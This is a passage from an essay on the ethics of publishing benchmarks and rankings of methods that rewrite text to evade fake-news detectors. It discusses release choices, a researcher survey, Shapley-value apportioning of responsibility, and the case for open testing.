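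CEval's film reviews would do little to train a fake-news detector, and a ranking based on them does little to help somebody evade one. CEval is mainly useful for explaining and testing classifiers in general, and Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude such non-security benefits from their framework. They suggest that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security, but they don't conclude that researchers should publish less, because that decision also depends on the other benefits.

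### What authors can hold back

Shevlane and Dafoe list basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained models and easy-to-use tools as things that researchers can release separately. Each helps a misuser in a different way, so withholding one removes only some of the help that publication would give.

| What the authors withhold | What a misuser loses | What defenders lose |
|---|---|---|
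| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The rewriting program | Ready-made code | An opponent to train against |
| The trained detectors | Targets to practise on | A common target for comparing attacks |
| The rewritten texts | Examples to imitate | Training data, and a way to check whether the meaning survived |
| Everything, for a few months | Time | The same time, unless platforms get early access |

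CEval, BODEGA, InCrediblAE and AdSent are examples of the first row. AdSent's developers released their code and data, and Przybyła and colleagues published their annotators' verdicts on the 600 InCrediblAE rewrites so that others could develop better measures of meaning. A better measure would help a propagandist check thousands of rewrites automatically. It would also let defenders correct bad labels in their training data and stop contests from rewarding useless rewrites. At present, the benefit to defenders seems larger than the benefit to propagandists.

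The RADAR results give a rough idea of what defenders lose under a compromise that releases data and detectors but withholds the rewriting program. A defender who has only a fixed set of fakes is in much the same position as the detector trained once on 2,500 of them, which scored about seven points lower than the one with an adaptive opponent. But the attackers in that experiment were small language models that anyone can download, so a determined defender or misuser could build one, and withholding the program mainly makes more work for both.

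Withholding trained detectors is easier to justify, because targets to practise on are among the more useful things a misuser can get from a contest. But if each team attacks a detector it trained itself, researchers can't tell whether one attack is stronger or merely had an easier target. Organisers could avoid this by keeping the detectors on a server and limiting the number of queries, which would also make the contest more realistic.

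The rewritten texts seem like the worst thing for a benchmark to withhold. Someone with a language model can produce their own examples in minutes, but readers without the texts can't check how often the rewriting preserved the meaning. People had to read rewrites to discover how badly the InCrediblAE leaderboard had ranked the teams on fact-checking.

Delaying release is an older practice. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It later released them in stages. Two master's students at Brown University soon built and published their own version, partly to show that anyone could. Grover's developers published its code and dataset but at first gave the larger trained models only to researchers who asked by email. They released those models to everyone several months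 later.

In computer security, delaying publication gives the software's maker time to write a patch, and about a month is often enough. A delay would be less useful for a benchmark of fake-news attacks. Researchers rarely know which platforms run which detectors, so they don't know whom to warn, and no platform can fully protect itself in a month if retraining stops only the attacks used in the retraining. The delay would be more useful if researchers spent it preparing a defence. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest putting extra work into defensive tools and publishing those first. For a benchmark, that could mean releasing a hardened detector and correctly labelled training data before the attacks.

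Ma and colleagues instead advise people how to use their method. They acknowledge that it could help someone write more deceptive misinformation, describe it as strictly a tool for defence, and recommend logging, human review and limits on use for anyone who runs the attacker as a test. Careful laboratories may well follow this advice, which burdens defenders very little, but it can't stop someone from misusing the program on their own computer.

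### How researchers handle dual use

These choices are usually up to authors, and many give them little attention. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed language researchers between April and June 2022, advertising the 23-question survey on Twitter, mailing lists and Reddit. Of the 256 people who began it, 48 finished. Among those 48, 77 per cent considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always.

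The largest group of respondents, 31.8 per cent, said they did nothing to prevent misuse. Another 22.7 per cent tried to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse, but did not explain how they identified them. Others wrote ethics statements or restricted access to what they had made. Only 37.5 per cent felt positive about their institutions' support, and 14 per cent had none.

With 48 respondents, the figure of 46 per cent could easily be off by 14 points in either direction. Almost all of them worked in Europe or North America. The survey probably also overstates concern, because people who care about dual use are more likely to finish a questionnaire on it. The spread of chatbots has since made misuse a much more familiar subject, so researchers may answer differently now.

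The respondents mostly discussed misuse when choosing a project and when writing it up, and paid less attention to it after submission. Kaffee and colleagues note that harms are often easier to identify once the code or data exist. They therefore wrote a short checklist for the later stages of research, to help authors decide how to limit misuse and to show readers what the authors had considered. They designed it to fit into the ethics checklists that conferences already use.

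The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in the field, has adopted a code of ethics that asks computing professionals to consider whether their work will be used in socially responsible ways. When Kaffee and colleagues wrote in 2023, ACL conferences had recently made statements on ethical impact mandatory. They found that ethical review still focused on harm to the individuals involved in a study, such as its participants, and gave less weight to the study's effects on society. A benchmark of film reviews has hardly any participants to protect, so ethical review with this focus would raise few objections to it.

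A required statement at least makes authors think about misuse, and some identify a real danger. But they can easily write that a method might help someone evade a fake-news detector without testing whether it does. Testing this requires an experiment with news, a suitable detector and people to read the results.

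## Does the risk belong to the method or to the benchmark?

The CEval statement makes its argument in one sentence and leaves out the steps between its condition and its conclusion. With those steps filled in, Nguyen and colleagues need something like this:

1. The methods alone are enough to get a false story past a detector with its claim intact.
2. A comparison of methods gives nobody an ability that the methods hadn't already given them.
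3. The risk of misuse belongs mainly to whatever creates the ability.
4. The benchmark's part of the risk is therefore minor.

"Minor" is ambiguous. At best, these steps show that the benchmark adds less risk than the methods do. An author deciding whether to publish needs to know whether the benchmark's risk is small enough to accept, and comparing it with a larger risk can't settle that.

### Are the methods enough, and does a ranking add an ability?

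The best evidence that the methods are enough is the success of general language models against style-based detectors, but those experiments didn't use CEval's specialised programs. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that CEval's methods include a prompted language model, Llama 2, but this reply weakens the conclusion. If anyone with a chatbot can already evade such detectors, then specialised programs such as MICE and GBDA add little to what a misuser can do, which is the same reason the benchmark looks harmless. Most of the risk would then come from general language models.

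A comparison can add ability by showing which existing method works, so the claim that it adds none is also weak. Suppose a burglar finds a drawer of 1,000 keys, one of which opens a particular door, and he can try three before an alarm sounds. His chance of getting in is 0.3 per cent, but it rises to 100 per cent if somebody labels the right key. Although the label can't open the door, it would be odd to say that it hadn't enabled him to get in.

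Several rewriting programs work moderately well, and even an uninformed choice often succeeds. Someone with a copy of the detector could also test every program privately. So a ranking comes close to creating a new ability only if few programs work and the misuser can't test them privately. A platform's secret detector may well prevent private testing, but nothing in the published comparisons suggests that few programs work.

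### Dividing the risk between two causes

People usually hold others besides a tool's creator responsible for considering its misuse. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, points out that most of us expect those who sell weapons, or cleaning chemicals that can be used to make illicit drugs, to think about what their customers may do. CEval's defenders can accept this and still say that the seller bears less responsibility than the creator. To check that claim, we need a rule for dividing an effect among its causes.

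Let *m* be the expected number of people misled because the methods exist, and let *b* be the expected number that the benchmark adds. Without the methods, the benchmark would mislead nobody because it would have nothing to rank. With both, the expected total is *m* + *b*.

One rule assigns each cause its counterfactual impact, which Sempere (2019) defines in *Shapley values* as the value of the world with the cause minus its value without it. Removing the methods would remove all the harm, so their impact is *m* + *b*. Removing the benchmark would remove only *b*, so its impact is *b*. These impacts add up to *m* + 2*b*, which is more than the total harm because the rule counts *b* twice.

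The Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games, avoids the double counting. It imagines the causes arriving one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

| Order of arrival | Added by the method | Added by the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Method, then benchmark | *m* | *b* |
| Benchmark, then method | *m* + *b* | 0 |
| Average | *m* + *b*/2 | *b*/2 |

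The shares now add up to the total, and causes that contribute equally get equal shares. EA Forum's *Shapley values* lists both among the rule's advantages.

The method's share exceeds the benchmark's by exactly *m*, so it is larger whenever *m* is above zero, which makes CEval's comparative claim nearly true by construction. Suppose the methods alone would mislead one person, and a benchmark raises the number to 1,001. The method's share is 501 and the benchmark's is 500, so the benchmark counts as the smaller cause even though publishing it misled 1,000 more people.

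The comparison also makes the benchmark look less harmful as the methods become more dangerous. If there would be 1,000 victims without the benchmark and it adds another 1,000, its share is 50 per cent. If there would be 99,000 without it, its share falls to 1 per cent, but it still adds 1,000 victims.

Authors deciding whether to publish should look at *b* rather than *b*/2 or a percentage. The methods are already public, so withholding the benchmark would prevent all of *b* and none of *m*. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to apportion harm afterwards, but a poor guide to this decision. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected to a cruder kind of sharing, in which each of five people who together save 100 lives gets credit for 20. Someone guided by such credit might join a rescue party that doesn't need them and let ten other people die when they could have saved them alone. In *Shapley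 Values II*, Sempere (2020) considers how Shapley values fare against Parfit's objections and outlines an impossibility theorem, according to which every rule for dividing credit is unsatisfactory in some way.

### When the two-cause model is too simple

Evasion also requires a detector that makes mistakes, as the earlier proof showed. If the detector's faults count as a third cause, they split *m* equally with the methods, which achieve nothing without them. All three causes are necessary for *b*, so each gets a third. With *m* = 90 and *b* = 30, the method and the detector's faults each get 55 and the benchmark gets 10. The method still accounts for more of the harm than the benchmark does, but its share is now less than half of the total and equal to that of the detector's faults.

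Adding the misuser as a fourth cause lowers the method's share to 37.5 and the benchmark's to 7.5. The benchmark's share was 15 in the two-cause model, and it fell only because the list of causes grew, since publishing the benchmark still misleads 30 more people.

A package that includes the methods' code, as CEval does, can be used on its own, so the assumption that a benchmark alone yields nothing fails. The Shapley calculation then gives the original publication of the methods *m*/2 and the benchmark *m*/2 + *b*, which reverses CEval's conclusion. But this overstates CEval's share, because the calculation averages over two orders of release, and in one of them CEval releases the programs before anyone has invented them. All four programs were already available, so the package added only *b*. That would change if an original program disappeared from the internet and CEval's copy remained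 available, or if a benchmark included a program that its inventors had never released.

Benchmarks also lead people to build new methods. Suppose a later team builds a program that it would not have built without the benchmark, and the program misleads *g* more people. The benchmark and the later team each get half of *g*, so the benchmark's share becomes *b*/2 + *g*/2. This exceeds the older methods' share of *m* + *b*/2 when *g* is more than twice *m*. Nobody knows *g* for CEval, but this is the most plausible way for a benchmark to become the larger cause. It also undermines the claim that comparisons create no ability, because here the comparison leads someone else to create one.

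### Secret programs and mistaken rankings

Suppose a laboratory tests ten programs that their owners have never released and publishes the ranking under code names. Misusers can't obtain the programs, so the ranking is useless to them until an owner releases the winner. Misusers then know which program to use, so the release adds *m* + *b*. The owner can't fairly treat *b* as the laboratory's responsibility, because the ranking was harmless until the release.

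Even without any code, the published report might help a skilled reader before then. If it explains that the winning program checks its drafts against the target classifier, the reader learns part of the method and could use it to build a similar program.

In CEval's case, by contrast, the methods came before the benchmark. If we assign credit in that order instead of averaging, the methods get *m* and the benchmark gets all of *b*. Whether the methods are the larger cause then depends on whether *m* exceeds *b*, which is no longer true by construction. It seems to be true for CEval's film reviews, where even a program chosen at random usually changed the label. The two values would be much closer for the InCrediblAE fact-checking results, where reading the human scores carefully could add nearly as much as a random choice of method already gives.

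A mistaken ranking makes *b* negative. If the methods would mislead 35 people and a bad ranking steers misusers to worse programs that mislead only 11, then *b* is −24 and the benchmark's share is −12. By this arithmetic, the authors prevented harm by making a mistake, and a later paper that corrected the ranking would add harm, even if it contained only true statements about public programs.

This result is absurd only if we read the shares as praise and blame. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Halpern, 2019) also uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members, but calculates that blame from beliefs about how the outcome might arise. On that approach, authors who expected their ranking to be accurate deserve the same blame, if any, whether or not it was. Authors also couldn't make a benchmark safe by getting it wrong on purpose, because defenders would then train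 and test their detectors on the wrong attacks.

### "Somebody else would publish it"

A similar comparison appeared within months of CEval, so it could be argued that each paper's counterfactual impact is close to zero. The Shapley value still assigns both papers some responsibility. If either comparison alone would add *b* to what the methods achieve, each paper gets *b*/6 and the methods get the remaining two-thirds of *b*.

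Philosophers discuss a similar problem. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein describes two assassins who don't know of each other and shoot the same victim. Either bullet alone would have been enough to kill. In a second case, the victim is hardier and dies only because both bullets hit. Bernstein argues that the idea of causal contribution is indeterminate here, and takes neither side on whether each assassin is more responsible in the first case, because his bullet was sufficient, or less responsible, because the victim would have died without it. But if "somebody else would have done it" were an excuse, it would excuse both assassins in the first case equally well, and hardly anyone would conclude that both are innocent.

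Douglas gives three replies to scientists who use this excuse. First, individuals can sometimes slow a field down. In January 2012 researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in work on making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible, and the pause lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it. Second, short delays may add up, since later discoveries build on earlier ones. Third, a scientist whose own contribution makes no difference may still have reason not to join a group that collectively enables wrongdoing, just as people may have reason to limit their carbon emissions.

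The excuse has a further problem, because it applies to benefits as much as to harms. Suppose a comparison does good worth *V* a year and harm worth *b* a year, both in the same units, and another team would publish an equivalent one after *T* years. Publishing now instead of leaving it to them changes the outcome by

(*V* − *b*) × *T*.

A short *T* makes the decision less important, but it doesn't make a harmful publication good. An author who argues that the harm would have happened anyway must accept that the scientific benefit would have too. The argument is better if the other team would be careless, for instance by releasing strong attacks without a defence, because the two publications would then not be equivalent.

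Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, gives more weight to the likelihood of independent discovery. He rejects the argument that any research is justified because someone will do it eventually, which he calls the "eventual" fallacy, but he allows it when *L* + *P* > *R*. *L* is the likelihood that others will discover and use the thing, *P* is the benefit of investigating it now, and *R* is the risk. For smallpox research he suggests *L* = 70, *P* = 10 and *R* = 90, so the research fails the test. The numbers are meant to be rough, but the rule has a serious flaw when the risk is small. With *R* = 5 and *L* = 90, it would permit research that had no benefit. A fake-news benchmark would nearly always pass, whether or not it was useful.

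### What the smaller cause ought to foresee

One person's blame doesn't shrink just because somebody else played a larger part. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another’s free intentional action*, argues that someone who intentionally creates the conditions for another person's free act, in a way that causes it, can be fully blameworthy for that act, though not necessarily solely blameworthy. The size of a person's causal contribution may matter even less in theories of complicity. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* discusses the view, best known from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, that people can be highly responsible for a group's wrong even if their own contribution was very small or imperceptible.

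These arguments don't make benchmark authors accomplices, because Kutz's theory concerns people who knowingly take part in a common project, and researchers who rank explanation programs share no project with a propagandist. The arguments do show that contributing little to a harm is a weak defence. A lookout who contributes very little to a burglary is still one of the burglars, while a shop that sold the crowbar in good faith may have contributed more and done nothing wrong.

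The authors therefore have a duty of ordinary foresight. In 2005 the InterAcademy Panel, a network of science academies, said that scientists should always consider the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of their work. Academies from more than 60 countries endorsed the statement, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. Neither this statement nor the checklist that Kaffee and colleagues wrote for language researchers exempts people who contribute less than others. In the checklist, Kaffee and colleagues ask authors to consider whether anything they create could help spread disinformation.

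The people who compare methods may even be better placed to foresee misuse than those who invent them. An inventor knows one program well, but a benchmark's authors run many side by side and may be the first to notice that one is unusually good at evading detection. With CEval, the benchmark's authors raised the possibility of evasion, and the inventors did not.

How much more they should have done depends on the danger. Douglas considers whether scientists could leave the assessment of misuse to governments and expert bodies, much as defence lawyers leave a just verdict to the court. He finds that this would at most excuse scientists in ordinary cases, and only if the expert bodies did their part, which they often don't. When the risk is clear and severe, scientists should make at least a cursory assessment themselves. A ranking based on film reviews hardly presents such a risk, so one sentence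 of warning may have been enough. A contest that hands out trained misinformation detectors calls for more thought about misuse.

The doctrine of double effect leads to a similar conclusion. As *Gain-of-Function Research* explains it, an act with a foreseen bad effect may be permissible if the act isn't wrong in itself, nobody intends the bad effect, the good effect doesn't come about through the bad one, and the good outweighs the bad. Publishing CEval easily meets the first three conditions, so whether it is permissible depends on whether its benefits outweigh *b*, regardless of the size of *m*.

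*Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* adds that scientists should ask whether another approach would bring similar benefits with less risk. CEval does well on this test, perhaps by accident. It was designed to compare explanation programs in general, and film reviews served that purpose while giving very little help to anyone trying to disguise a hoax. Researchers who study fake-news detectors have no such substitute because they have to use news.

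### The case for testing in the open

Suppose a consumer magazine bought ten sets of lock picks from ordinary shops, tried each on twenty common locks and printed the full table of results. Householders could use the table to choose a lock, but burglars could also use it to choose a set of picks. The magazine couldn't print the full results for householders without also making them available to burglars.

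CEval tested several methods against only one classifier per dataset, so its results rank the methods but don't help anybody choose a classifier. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they would need several different classifiers to know how far their findings generalise. Adding them would help a misuser slightly, by showing which methods work against many classifiers. It would help defenders more, because they could see which classifiers resist those methods.

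Locksmiths have argued about openness for much longer than computer scientists. In *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?*, Blaze reprints an 1853 argument for it by the lock inventor A. C. Hobbs. Rogues, Hobbs wrote, "know already much more than we can teach them", so silence about a weak lock keeps only honest people ignorant. He compared it with the scandal over watered-down London milk, where publicity taught customers to be careful and taught milkmen nothing new, though some people had worried it would teach them to cheat. A century later, the standard textbook on opening safes advised readers to destroy the book once they had mastered the skill. Blaze observes that such secrecy makes it hard for buyers to learn whether a lock has a known weakness, and wonders whether it protects locksmiths more than their customers.

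Blaze had reason to ask, because many locksmiths were furious when he published the master-key method in 2003. But Schneier writes in *Locks and Full Disclosure* that locksmiths and criminals had known the technique for over a century, while the customers who bought master-key systems knew nothing about it.

Publishing flaws can also force companies to fix them. In *Debating Full Disclosure*, Schneier recalls that software companies ignored security flaws that researchers reported to them, and started fixing them only when researchers published complete details. The makers of fake-news detectors have a similar incentive to ignore their products' weakness against rewritten text. A company can truthfully advertise that its detector is right about 98 per cent of ordinary articles, and customers can't easily discover that it misses a large share of reworded hoaxes. Misusers can discover this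 by testing the detector privately, and the seller may know it too, but customers may not find out unless someone publishes tests.

Open code matters as well as open results. People who sell detectors or invent attacks have reasons to prefer some test conditions to others, and outsiders can check a ranking properly only if they can rerun it. Restricting access would also burden legitimate users, as Kaffee and colleagues point out, and students and small organisations would probably find it hardest to get permission.

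Hobbs's argument is weaker where rogues don't already know the trick, or where honest people can't do anything about it. A propagandist surely knows that a hoax can be reworded, but may not know which program does it best. And a householder who learns that a lock is weak can buy another, whereas someone reading a news feed can't replace the platform's detector. Readers benefit from an open test only if platforms, or the companies that supply them, act on the results. This is a reason for benchmarks to rank detectors as well as attacks, since a platform can act on such a ranking by choosing a better detector.
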